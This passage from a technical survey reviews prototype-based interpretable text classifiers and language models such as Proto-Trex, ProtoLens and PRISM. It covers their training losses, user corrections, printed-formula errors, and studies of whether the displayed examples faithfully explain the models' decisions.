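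For one film review, ProtoLens matched "highly entertaining flick" with a prototype about entertaining films (similarity 0.708, weight 0.985) and "some great actors playing these characters" with one about good acting (similarity 0.730, weight 0.931). The matches contributed 0.70 and 0.68, respectively. Users can check each match separately, which is much easier than working out what two whole reviews have in common. As with HardKuma, though, the network can receive words near the edge of a passage at partial strength.

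The table shows some of the 2024 accuracy results. MPNet is a transformer without prototypes, and the word-count model ignores word order.

| Model | IMDB film reviews | Yelp | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 84.6% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Word counts | 87.7% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| ProSeNet | 86.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| ProtoLens | 90.3% | 96.2% | 96.3% |

ProtoLens had the highest accuracy on all three datasets and on two others. But on IMDB, MPNet did worse than simple word counts, which suggests that Wei and Zhu did not get the best accuracy it could achieve. The results support the claim that matching passages works better than matching whole reviews more strongly than they support the claim that prototypes improve on an ordinary transformer.

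*ProtoSiTex* (2025) also works with parts of sentences, but for documents that can have several labels. In training, it first finds prototypes by grouping similar passages without using the labels, then learns how the prototypes relate to the labels.

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, use prototypes to explain a classifier that has none, a large language model. They have the model label texts, then train a prototype network, ProtoSurE, to give the same labels. ProtoSurE measures how similar each sentence is to its learned prototypes, multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight, and adds up the products. In their example of a hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about helpful staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45.

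Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model 89.58% of the time on average. For about one text in ten, it would therefore explain a label that the language model did not choose. Even when the labels match, the explanation is post hoc, because ProtoSurE, not the language model, adds 0.87, 0.70 and 0.45.

### Prototypes in models that write text

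A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is also a kind of classification, with tens of thousands of possible labels. An ordinary model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, z, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, split this last step into parts. Each prototype in their model, PRISM, is a list of numbers of the same length as z. PRISM computes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero, and keeps only the highest ones, such as the top 32 out of 16,384. If aᵢ is the similarity that remains for prototype pᵢ, the scores are

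Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ × Wpᵢ

where r, the residual, is the part of z that the prototypes don't account for. The contribution of a prototype to a particular word is its similarity multiplied by its own fixed score for that word.

Suppose z is (2, 1), the active prototypes are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights for the word "glue" are (1, 2). The similarities of z to the two prototypes are 0.894 and 0.447. Each prototype has a fixed score of 2 for "glue", so (2, 0) contributes 1.79 and (0, 1) contributes 0.89. The residual adds the remaining 1.32, for a total of 4, the same score an ordinary output layer would compute from z.

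The parts always add up in this way, even with random prototypes, because the residual makes up any difference. The breakdown is informative only if training makes the residual small and gives the prototypes recognizable meanings. Ley and colleagues measured the residual's contribution in a small model trained on children's stories. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was about 3.5. Removing the residual raised it to 6.6, and removing the prototypes raised it to over 11,000, so the predictions depended mostly on the prototypes but also on the residual.

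One of those stories contains the words "it can be fixed with a little", which the model has to continue. A prototype for common phrases raised the score of "bit", one for practical actions raised "help" and "work", and a third raised "love", "care" and "kindness". Twelve other prototypes were active. Each prototype in PRISM is the center of a group of similar contexts, whereas sentence-level Proto-Trex ties each prototype to one training example. The user sees several of these contexts, the words the prototype favors, and a short name that another language model has written for it.

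Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models on 10 billion tokens of text each and compared their average scores on seven tests of language understanding and knowledge.

| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89 | 48.95 |
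| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.67 | 47.32 |

The largest PRISM model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored no lower than the ordinary model on these tests, although its perplexity was still slightly worse (15.96 versus 15.24). This doesn't show that increasing a model's size prevents lower scores, because that model came from a later run with different settings, including 32 active prototypes instead of 256. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM matched the ordinary model only after training on five times as much text. PRISM requires little extra computation, and the largest PRISM model trained at 97.3% of the ordinary model's speed.

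Because the contributions are separate, a developer can also change them as the model generates text. Ley and colleagues picked out 86 prototypes that favored sexual vocabulary and subtracted five times their contributions. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model's average rating of the sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while its rating of the text's quality stayed at about 1.0. Subtracting the contributions once would have cancelled them, so subtracting five times as much pushed the model away from such words.

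Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, use prototypes inside the model instead of at its output. In an ordinary transformer, self-attention lets each word draw information directly from earlier words. Their model, ProtoT, passes this information through 32 channels in every layer, each with its own prototype. When the model processes a word, it writes more of that word's information into the channels whose prototypes match it best. For word i, channel k then holds the weighted average

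Σ βₖ^(i−j) × wⱼₖ × V(xⱼ) / Σ βₖ^(i−j) × wⱼₖ, summed over every earlier word j

where V(xⱼ) is the information from word j, wⱼₖ is how strongly that word matched the channel's prototype, and βₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older words fade. If βₖ is 0.5 and the last three words matched with strengths of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, from oldest to newest, they make up 24%, 6% and 71% of the average. The current word then reads most from the channels that match it best.

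A prototype here is a filter, not a stored example, so Yordanov and colleagues find out what it responds to by looking for the texts that activate it most. In such texts, GPT-5.1 identified an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, compared with 5.0 per attention head in an ordinary transformer. The prototypes are easier to name, but many still mix several topics.

ProtoT also has no formula for dividing a word's score exactly among its prototypes, because their outputs pass through several more layers. The researchers instead disable a prototype and measure what changes. Disabling one that responded to female terms lowered the probability of "women" by 3.13% on average and 16.60% at most, and barely affected the model's predictions in general.

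The next table compares ProtoT with a transformer that uses Llama 3's design and with Mamba and DeltaNet, two other designs that avoid ordinary self-attention. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The writing score comes from a language model that compared the models' texts in pairs.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
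| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

ProtoT scored four points lower on GLUE than the Llama-style transformer, but the judge preferred ProtoT's texts. All four models were tiny by current standards and were trained on about 250 million tokens, so the ranking might change at a larger scale.

ProtoT is particularly weak on long texts. When the researchers increased the text available to a smaller version from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the Llama-style model's fell from 62.7 to 61.9. They attribute this to the channels, which must compress everything the model has read into a fixed number of averages. The same compression makes ProtoT faster than the Llama-style model at generating text once the context reaches 32,000 tokens.

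## Learning prototypes, showing them as text and correcting them

A prototype has to help predict the labels and be readable to a person. These aims can conflict, because the list of numbers most useful for prediction may not be the embedding of any real text. Schramowski and colleagues train Proto-Trex with a loss that covers both aims, then adjust the prototypes so that they can be shown as text.

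### The loss, term by term

The loss adds up six terms:

loss = classification error + λ₁ × clustering + λ₂ × separation + λ₃ × distribution + λ₄ × diversity + λ₅ × Σ|w|

The classification error is the usual cross-entropy, and it is the only term that trains the final layer to give correct labels. The next four terms control where the prototypes lie among the embeddings of the training texts. In the table, eᵢ is the embedding of text i, pⱼ is prototype j, n is the number of texts and m is the number of prototypes.

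| Term | Intended form | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | −(1/n) Σᵢ max sim(eᵢ, pⱼ), over prototypes of the text's own label | A text resembles none of its label's prototypes |
| Separation | (1/n) Σᵢ max sim(eᵢ, pⱼ), over prototypes of other labels | A text closely resembles a prototype of the wrong label |
| Distribution | −(1/m) Σⱼ max sim(eᵢ, pⱼ), over all texts | A prototype lies far from every real text |
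| Diversity | (1/m) Σⱼ max sim(pⱼ, pₖ), over other prototypes of the same label | Several prototypes stand for the same thing |

The paper prints "min" in all four places. The slip probably comes from earlier image networks, which used distances. The closest prototype has the smallest distance but the largest similarity. Suppose a positive review has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to two positive prototypes. The intended clustering term raises the 0.9. The printed one would raise the 0.2, and over many reviews it would pull all the positive prototypes to the same place. The printed separation term would push away the wrong-label prototype already furthest from the text instead of the closest one. The printed diversity term also compares prototypes with those of other labels, so it would not prevent duplicates within a label.

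In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) reused the Proto-Trex code and report that the formulas printed in the Proto-Trex paper contain mistakes but the code is correct. They also kept the final layer's weights positive, as the code does, which confirms that the formula restricting those weights should be max(w, 0).

The last term penalizes the sizes of those weights. Schramowski and colleagues say it keeps the network from overfitting or relying too much on one prototype. It limits large weights, but it doesn't favor spreading the evidence across prototypes, because one weight of 8 incurs the same penalty as four weights of 2. With λ₅ at 0.001, a weight of 8 adds only 0.008 to the loss.

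Fanconi and colleagues tested the terms by removing one at a time. They trained networks with ten prototypes per label on film-review sentences, then measured accuracy after taking away the top one, two or three prototypes.

| Loss | All prototypes | Top one removed | Top two removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.46% | 80.16% | 62.15% | 27.89% |
| No clustering | 82.56% | 58.03% | 38.91% | 29.61% |
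| No separation | 83.37% | 66.94% | 40.11% | 23.10% |
| No distribution | 82.99% | 82.70% | 78.77% | 57.21% |
| No diversity | 82.41% | 80.21% | 56.49% | 25.11% |
| No weight penalty | 82.51% | 79.59% | 55.20% | 25.16% |

None of the terms made the network noticeably more accurate when all the prototypes were in place, so the case for using these terms rests on the explanations. Without clustering, removing a single prototype lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. Fanconi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network drew on many prototypes instead of the most similar one. It could equally mean that the network depended more heavily on its top prototype. The test can't distinguish between these interpretations, because removing one prototype also changes the predicted label when the two labels' scores are close.

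Dropping the distribution term did no harm, and Fanconi and colleagues suggest leaving it out. They point out that the code searches for the nearest text within each small batch, not the whole training set, so every prototype has to be near some text in every batch. In the second half of training, they also moved the prototypes onto real texts every fifth pass, which may have made the term redundant.

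### Moving a prototype onto a real text

Even a well-placed prototype is a list of numbers that can't be reliably turned back into a sentence. For networks that compare whole texts, Schramowski and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the embedding of its nearest training text, then retrain the final layer. The text shown to the user is then the one whose embedding the network uses.

Suppose the learned prototype is (0.6, 0.8) and the nearest training text has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Although their cosine similarity is 0.96, moving the prototype to the text's embedding lowers its similarity to a review at (0, 1) from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises its similarity to a review at (1, 0) from 0.6 to 0.8. Retraining can give the prototype a larger weight to offset the decrease, but that also magnifies the effect of the increase.

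The table shows balanced accuracy before and after projection, averaged over five runs.

| Transformer | Yelp | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 94.13 → 93.59 | 83.23 → 80.05 | 83.11 → 73.19 |
| CLIP | 93.41 → 87.16 | 73.62 → 63.52 | 80.74 → 67.75 |

Before projection, the prototype networks were within two points of the same transformers without prototypes. On toxic comments, SBERT lost 11.2 points in all, 9.9 of them from projection. This may be because a learned prototype can lie between several kinds of toxic comment, while a real comment usually represents only one. With only five prototypes per label, the network would then have none similar to many of the other kinds.

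Projection worked badly for the networks that compare a few words at a time, so Schramowski and colleagues left those prototypes unchanged after training. They display the nearest passage in the training data for each one, but the network computes similarity with the learned vector, which the passage only approximates.

### Correcting the prototypes

Because the prototypes are few and readable, users can inspect them all and change the ones they dislike. Schramowski and colleagues call this interactive version iProto-Trex. Users who know what they want can remove a prototype, add one or replace one with a sentence of their own, and the program then retrains the final layer. If they only know that a prototype is poor, they can have the program retrain it while the good ones stay fixed, starting either from its current position (fine-tuning) or from scratch (re-initialization).

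Soft replacement lies between these. The user suggests a sentence and a certainty c from 0 to 1, and training should pull the old prototype towards the sentence. The printed formula is again at odds with the aim, because minimizing it would push the two apart. A form that fits the description is

λ₆ × max(0, c − sim(old prototype, suggested sentence))

If the similarity is already 0.6, a certainty of 0.5 has no effect, while a certainty of 0.9 pulls the prototype closer.

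In the paper's example, an influential prototype for negative restaurant reviews is a complaint about "horrible customer service" and indifference to safety features. A user finds it unsatisfactory and eventually proposes "They offer a bad service."

| Correction | Resulting prototype | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | Customer service and safety | 93.64% |
| Remove | – | 93.61% |
| Add | "They offer a bad service." | 93.79% |
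| Replace | "They offer a bad service." | 93.78% |
| Re-initialize | Delivery, rude staff, small portions and prices | 93.80% |
| Fine-tune | Same as re-initialize | 93.81% |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.5 | Same as re-initialize | 93.81% |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.9 | Food, service and "cheesy" entertainment | 93.79% |
| Soft replacement, c = 1 | "They offer a bad service." | 93.79% |

At a certainty of 0.5, the suggestion made no difference, because any two clearly negative prototypes already have a similarity above 0.5. Every correction except removal left accuracy between 93.64% and 93.81%. These differences are too small to count as improvements, since the uncorrected network's average over five runs has a margin of ±0.16 points.

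The example shows that someone can edit the network without making it less accurate. However, the user is hypothetical, and Schramowski and colleagues did not test whether real users would choose good replacements or understand the network better afterwards. "They offer a bad service" is easy to read, but it adds little to the label "negative". For a review that calls the staff available but limited in their knowledge, the top prototype before correction was about staff who treat customers as a bother, with a similarity of 0.58. After correction it was "They offer a bad service", which is shorter but matches slightly less well, with a similarity of 0.50.

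Users can also shorten prototypes used to compare whole texts. The program cuts each one after two sentences or 15 tokens and keeps the shorter version only if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8, a threshold the user can change. Some shortened prototypes stop mid-sentence, such as a complaint that ends with "didn't get our entree for".

Pruning left accuracy at 93.64% but changed the explanations. Before pruning, the "hidden gem" prototype ranked first for the earlier review praising "good food and kind service". Afterwards, it fell out of the top four, and the prototype about great service and awesome food ranked first. The program had not shortened that prototype, and its similarity to the review was still 0.84, but retraining had raised its weight from 3.04 to 5.02. Two equally accurate networks can therefore have different top-ranked prototypes for the same label.

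### Prototypes without a text of their own

A developer can also skip projection and explain each prototype by the training texts around it. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) does this in a network that labels sentences from news articles as propaganda or not. Despite its name, it is a separate design from Proto-Trex. The ProtoTEx network has 20 prototypes, each a freely learned vector, and computes the label from the sentence's distances to them. The user sees the training sentence closest to each of the most influential prototypes.

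Propaganda has recognizable features, such as loaded language, but ordinary sentences have little in common except that they lack these features. Das and colleagues therefore use 19 prototypes for propaganda and one for everything else. They train the two classes' prototypes separately. Training alternates between moving the prototypes towards training sentences and adjusting the transformer and final layer so that sentences also move towards their nearest prototype.

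At first, many prototypes had the same neighbors. Das and colleagues took the five nearest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes and found only 17 different sentences among the 100. Rescaling the distances with instance normalization increased that number to 88. It also raised F1, averaged over the two classes, from 0.69 to 0.75, the same as the underlying transformer without prototypes. A simpler version without the negative prototype or the alternating training scored 0.62.

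Unlike Schramowski and colleagues, they also tested the explanations on people, collecting 540 responses about 20 sentences. Participants who saw only the sentence correctly judged whether it was propaganda 59% of the time. The table shows how participants did when they also saw the model's label and five of its examples. The researchers sampled the responses to simulate models of different accuracy.

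| Accuracy of the model | Correct judgments with label and examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 84% |

The explanations helped people when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong, although the researchers had warned them that it was wrong half the time. Even when participants didn't see the model's label, examples from a model that was always wrong lowered their accuracy to 38%. When participants had to guess the model's label from its examples, they were right 50% of the time, only slightly more often than with randomly chosen examples (43.3%).

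### Highlighting the part that matches

When a prototype is shown as a whole training sentence, the user has to work out which part of it matters. Fanconi and colleagues highlight words in both the input and the prototype. They delete up to ten words, one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal most reduces the similarity between the two texts. They then highlight the smallest set of deleted words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop in similarity. The same prototype can have different highlights when compared with different inputs.

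On film-review sentences, removing the words highlighted by the newer method lowered the model's probability for its label by 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for a model of the Lei type. The test gives the newer method an advantage, because that method chooses words by deleting them from the input to the same network that the test uses. The method is also post hoc, since the network computes the label from the whole sentence.

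In ProtoLens, by contrast, the passage is part of the calculation. Wei and Zhu (2025), in *ProtoLens*, the conference version of their 2024 preprint, emphasize that this gives explanations at a finer level than whole sentences. The network works best when it searches for the match in stretches of five words. Once it has estimated the passage's center and width σ, a word at distance d from the center gets the strength

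min(1, max(0, (R + σ − d)/R))

where R sets how gradually the passage fades out. If R and σ are both 2, words up to two places from the center count fully, those three places away count half, and those four places away don't count at all.

ProtoLens also moves its prototypes towards real text gradually instead of projecting them in one step. Wei and Zhu first group the training sentences into clusters and keep the 50 nearest each cluster's center. During training, they find the three kept sentences most similar to each prototype and average their embeddings. A prototype far from that average moves a fixed distance towards it, and a nearby one moves almost onto it. The user sees the three sentences, which together indicate what the prototype stands for, although none has its exact embedding.

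This alignment raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points across five datasets, whereas projection lowered it in Proto-Trex. A diversity term added 1.1 to 3.1 points. Its printed formula has the wrong sign, since minimizing the total distance between prototypes would draw them together.

Showing the passage beside the prototype lets a user spot a doubtful comparison. In a negative review of a disaster film, ProtoLens matched "cheap special effects" with sentences about poor effects, which is fair. It also matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" with sentences by people who had to force themselves to keep watching or gave up halfway. The similarity was 0.676 and the weight −0.809, so this match contributed −0.55. But the reviewer had stayed to the end without quite meaning to, which might even be mild praise. A highlight alone would show that the network used the phrase, but not what the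 phrase was compared with.

*ProtoSiTex*, which handles texts with several labels, splits sentences at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons. The two halves of "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" can therefore match different prototypes. The network assigns each part to its most similar prototype, adds up those prototypes' scores for each label and caps each total at 1. Users read a description of each prototype that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote by summarizing the training passages closest to it. The researchers call the model "semi-interpretable" because its embeddings, attention and method of combining scores remain opaque.

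The table gives F1 for eight aspects of hotel reviews and accuracy for the other two tasks. RoBERTa-Large, the transformer inside ProtoSiTex, is used here without prototypes.

| Model | Hotel aspects | Film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.23 | 96.34 | 83.18 |
| ProtoSiTex | 87.22 | 96.57 | 84.17 |
| ProtoTEx | 77.24 | 92.39 | 75.28 |
| ProtoLens | 74.31 | 91.10 | 50.59 |

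ProtoSiTex was about as accurate as the plain transformer on all three tasks. Its lead over the older prototype networks is less reliable, because two of them, ProtoLens and ProSeNet, probably failed to learn the hotel review task. They had identical scores on every measure for that task, including a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, which a model would get by assigning the same labels to every review.

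Splitting at punctuation can also lead to missed labels. For "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls", ProtoSiTex assigned the label for rooms but missed the one for location. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the prototypes. The sentence also has no comma, so the network treated it as one part and matched it with a single prototype.

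## Whether the displayed example explains the decision

A prototype network is designed to score a label by multiplying each similarity by a fixed weight and adding the results. A user who has all of Proto-Trex's similarities and weights can therefore redo the sum and confirm the label. In the restaurant example, the "hidden gem" prototype added 4.20 to the positive score, a number that comes directly from the model's calculation and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards.

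The guarantee doesn't cover the similarities themselves. The network computes each one from embeddings produced by a transformer that is as opaque as any other. The user learns that a review and a prototype have a similarity of 0.52, but has to guess what they have in common.

A reader could easily guess wrong about what the network matched between a sentence and its prototype, as two examples from Fanconi and colleagues illustrate. Both are film-review sentences whose most important prototype praises a "bright, intelligent, and humanly funny film". One calls a comedy "savory and hilarious", so a reader might conclude that the network matched the humor. The other praises a director and cast for overcoming a predictable outcome and doesn't mention humor. The network may have compared only the sentiment both times, or something different each time.

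Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, point out that people also explain decisions by resemblance, but that this works only if the listener finds the two things similar for the same reasons as the speaker. They conclude that a prototype network is interpretable only if the inputs it scores as similar are exactly those that people find similar. That condition may be too strict, because a network that compared only sentiment would violate it by scoring praise for a hotel as similar to praise for a film, yet a user who knew that it compared only sentiment could follow its explanations. Proto-Trex, however, doesn't give users any such rule for what it compares.

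### The two tests of Proto-Trex

Friedrich and colleagues tested faithfulness on film reviews. They deleted the words that human annotators had highlighted to measure comprehensiveness, and kept only those words to measure sufficiency. They also removed the top prototype for each text and measured the network's balanced accuracy again.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy without top prototype | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
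|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.05% | 69.66% | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| GPT-2 | 84.57% | 49.91% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SBERT, after user corrections | 80.24% | 70.76% | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| GPT-2, after user corrections | 84.80% | 55.74% | 0.13 | 0.02 |

On average, deleting the annotators' words lowered SBERT's probability for its label by 0.22, and keeping only those words raised it by 0.08. The network therefore responds to words that people regard as evidence. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that their networks are generally faithful, but this test doesn't involve the prototypes. A program that displayed the wrong prototypes, or none, would get the same scores. The network might also rely more on words that no annotator marked. The researchers call the comprehensiveness scores (the drops in probability after deletion) high, but they report none for randomly chosen words or for the same transformers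 without prototypes, so it is hard to judge whether 0.22 is high.

Removing the top prototype does test part of the explanation. With GPT-2, accuracy fell by almost 35 points to 49.91%, so the top prototype often decided the label. Accuracy could have fallen well below the level of guessing, because the removal pushes every text away from the label the network chose. If it reversed every label, accuracy would be about 15%. If right and wrong labels were equally likely to change, about half of them changed with GPT-2 and about 17% with SBERT. Most of SBERT's labels would then have been the same without the top example, so showing only that example would leave out other evidence that was enough to produce the label.

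Accuracy also drops sharply partly because the top prototype is, by definition, the largest term in the sum. Friedrich and colleagues don't compare this drop with the effect of removing a random prototype. The test also doesn't check whether the displayed text describes what the network responded to. If the program showed a recipe beside the top prototype instead of a film review, removing that prototype would still lower accuracy from 84.57% to 49.91%. This matters most for GPT-2, because its prototypes skip projection, so the displayed passage only approximates the vector that the researchers removed.

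### Evidence from image networks

Most research on how a network's similarity scores differ from human judgment is about image classifiers, especially ProtoPNet, which identifies birds by comparing parts of photographs.

Hoffmann and colleagues added faint noise to bird photographs to make ProtoPNet match a prototype to the wrong part of the bird. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterwards. The noise changed each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice, and the network still identified the species correctly. The researchers tried this on 200 photographs and counted a success if they moved the match for any of the five most similar prototypes. They succeeded with 99.5% of the photographs for one version of the network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such noise lowered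 these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

Such noise rarely occurs by accident, so their other experiment is more relevant to everyday use. They saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves slight marks that people hardly notice. One network identified 80.19% of test photographs correctly when the files had the same pattern of compression, but only 44.75% when none was compressed. It had learned to use the compression marks to identify species, but its explanations showed only similar-looking bird parts. When LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup messages, a reader could see that something was wrong, but a user of this network would have seen a reasonable comparison between two birds. Compressing random photographs from every species during training largely closed the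 gap in accuracy.

A prototype should also match the same feature each time. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, tested this with bird photographs in which annotators had marked 15 body parts. They drew a box around the spot that best matched each prototype and recorded the parts inside it. A prototype counted as consistent if the same part was in the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the underlying image network. One inconsistent prototype for a cuckoo matched the wing in some photographs and the belly or feet in others.

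Huang and colleagues also added random noise and found that the box still contained exactly the same parts in 53.8% to 60.4% of cases. This measure of stability is strict, because a small shift that brings one more part into the box counts as a change. Their own network reached 56.5% to 72.0% for consistency and 63.5% to 72.1% for stability, and it was also more accurate. Some of the problem is therefore fixable. But even if a prototype always matches the head, the reader has to guess whether the network is comparing the color, the shape of the beak or the texture of the feathers.

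In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with parts of car photographs. For each original prototype, they chose the car part with the most similar embedding, then adjusted the final layer. The most accurate version still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before, though the smallest version fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the classifier matched a bird's eye with a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

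The network had about 2,000 prototypes, and similarities to that many fixed points can locate an embedding quite precisely, whatever the points depict. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes are meaningful. This is obvious when the prototypes show car parts, but a user would probably have accepted the comparisons if the prototypes had shown bird parts. Baniecki and Biecek call this confirmation bias. They also showed that someone who controls training can make a medical image classifier change its label in response to a hidden mark while its explanation stays almost the same.

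*Tell me why* (2025) applies the consistency and stability tests to another set of bird images and adds a simpler measure, the share of the total score that comes from the displayed prototypes. Developers could easily compute this for text. In the restaurant example, the top prototype supplied 48% of the sum of the four contributions that the user saw.

### What people conclude from prototypes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies of image explanations with 50 participants each. In one type of study, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the explanation for a model's prediction, with the species name hidden, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones.

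In another type of task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. When the networks had identified the photograph correctly, participants chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% of the time with heatmaps that highlighted parts of the photograph. They were right only 26.4% of the time when the heatmap network was wrong, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

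Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship, but the statistics they report correspond to only about ten data points, so the researchers could have missed a moderate one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these studies. People's ratings of vague qualities vary a lot. The display also hid the network's similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. Kim and colleagues simplified the display because pilot studies suggested that the full explanations would overwhelm participants. Their results may therefore underestimate what an expert could learn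 from the full version, but it may be of little use to anyone else.

The participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would give them up only for a model that was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

*ProtoSSL* (2026), which uses recordings of the heart's electrical activity, similarly argues that researchers have to measure, for each model, whether people find its prototypes similar to the input. Seven final-year medical students judged whether the prototypes were good examples of a diagnosis and whether they convincingly matched a patient's recording. The students did not necessarily prefer the better classifier's prototypes. The study included only correct predictions, so it could not test whether a convincing match would mislead a doctor when the model was wrong.

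### Tests on text

Two studies described earlier are the closest text equivalents of these experiments. People usually agreed with ProSeNet about which review was most similar, a more encouraging result than ProtoTree's on birds. But examples from a ProtoTEx model that was always wrong made people worse at spotting propaganda, even when they didn't see the model's label. Convincing but misleading examples are a problem for text too.

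The other image tests appear to have no equivalent for text classifiers. Nobody seems to have measured how often a text prototype matches the same kind of content, replaced a review classifier's prototypes with sentences about an unrelated subject, or counted how often a small edit changes the top prototypes but not the label. There is also no comparison of Proto-Trex's similarity scores with people's judgments.

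Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested three transformers with and without prototypes on altered film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. They used five programs that make small changes to a text, such as typos or synonyms, until the classifier gets the label wrong. Prototypes lowered the programs' success rate in every comparison. The most effective program, for example, made BERT mislabel 99.9% of film reviews without prototypes and 79.8% with them.

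However, these results favor prototype networks, because Sourati and colleagues chose the best settings for each one from up to 270 combinations, according to how well the network resisted the attacks. The researchers also tested the networks on altered texts that had already fooled other classifiers. With the best settings, prototype networks did better than ordinary ones in 93.7% of these comparisons, but averaged over all settings they did better in only 31.2%. Adding altered texts to an ordinary classifier's training data worked better than prototypes in 71.2% of comparisons. Clustering the training texts more tightly around the prototypes made the networks easier to fool, although developers do this partly to make prototypes easier to interpret.

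A classifier's explanation can change even when its label doesn't. In one example, an encyclopedia entry about a professor emerita was changed to describe a "poet and scholar". The classifier still labeled it "Agent", the category for people, but the second most important prototype changed from one for people to one for creative works. A single example can't show how common such changes are.

In another example, the program changed "saint" to "street" in an entry about a Welsh saint, and the label changed from "Agent" to "Place". The top two prototypes also changed from people to places. Sourati and colleagues take this as evidence that prototypes help explain the error. The new prototypes do show that the network treated the saint as a place, but a user could learn that from the label. The training texts closest to one of them describe an American air base in Okinawa and a Turkish resort,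 which would alert a user to the mistake without pointing to the word "street". Sourati and colleagues observe that the meaning of their prototypes depended mostly on the label. If so, a user who sees a prototype may learn little more than that the text resembles descriptions of other places. They also say that proving the networks interpretable is beyond the scope of their paper.

Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE, a prototype network that imitates a language model, by deleting the sentences it ranked as most important and running the language model again. ProtoSurE's average comprehensiveness was 0.235, compared with 0.164 for integrated gradients, and its sufficiency was slightly better (0.131 versus 0.141, where lower is better). These results show that ProtoSurE is good at finding sentences that matter to the language model, but not that the sentences matter because they resemble the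 displayed prototypes. ProtoSurE also receives word-importance scores computed from the language model itself, so part of its success may come from those scores.

### Making the resemblance explicit

The method of Fanconi and colleagues answers part of the criticism by highlighting the words in the input and the prototype that contribute most to the similarity between them. In their test, the highlighted input words alone preserved the model's label well, with a sufficiency score of 2.63 percentage points compared with 5.81 for a model of the Lei type. They did not test the highlights in the prototype. They acknowledge that the encoder remains a black box and cite the bird experiments, which Fanconi had worked on.

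Their network also learns which parts of an embedding should count towards similarity. It gives each dimension a weight:

sim(u, v) = Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / (√(Σ wᵢuᵢ²) × √(Σ wᵢvᵢ²))

Suppose two texts have the embeddings (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.28, but if the network gives the second dimension a weight of zero, the similarity becomes 1. Weighting the dimensions improved accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons, by more than seven points in one case, but it also allows two texts to count as identical even if they differ completely in the dimensions the network ignores. A user could inspect the weights, but individual dimensions of an embedding rarely have a clear meaning.

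Another answer is to name the features that a prototype's texts share. *MD-ProTector* (2026), a method for detecting text written by language models, describes each of its 16 prototypes by 21 measurable features. To test whether the descriptions were stable, the researchers split the test texts in half 50 times and compared the descriptions from the two halves. The average cosine similarity was 0.837 for prototypes of machine-written text and 0.908 for prototypes of human text.

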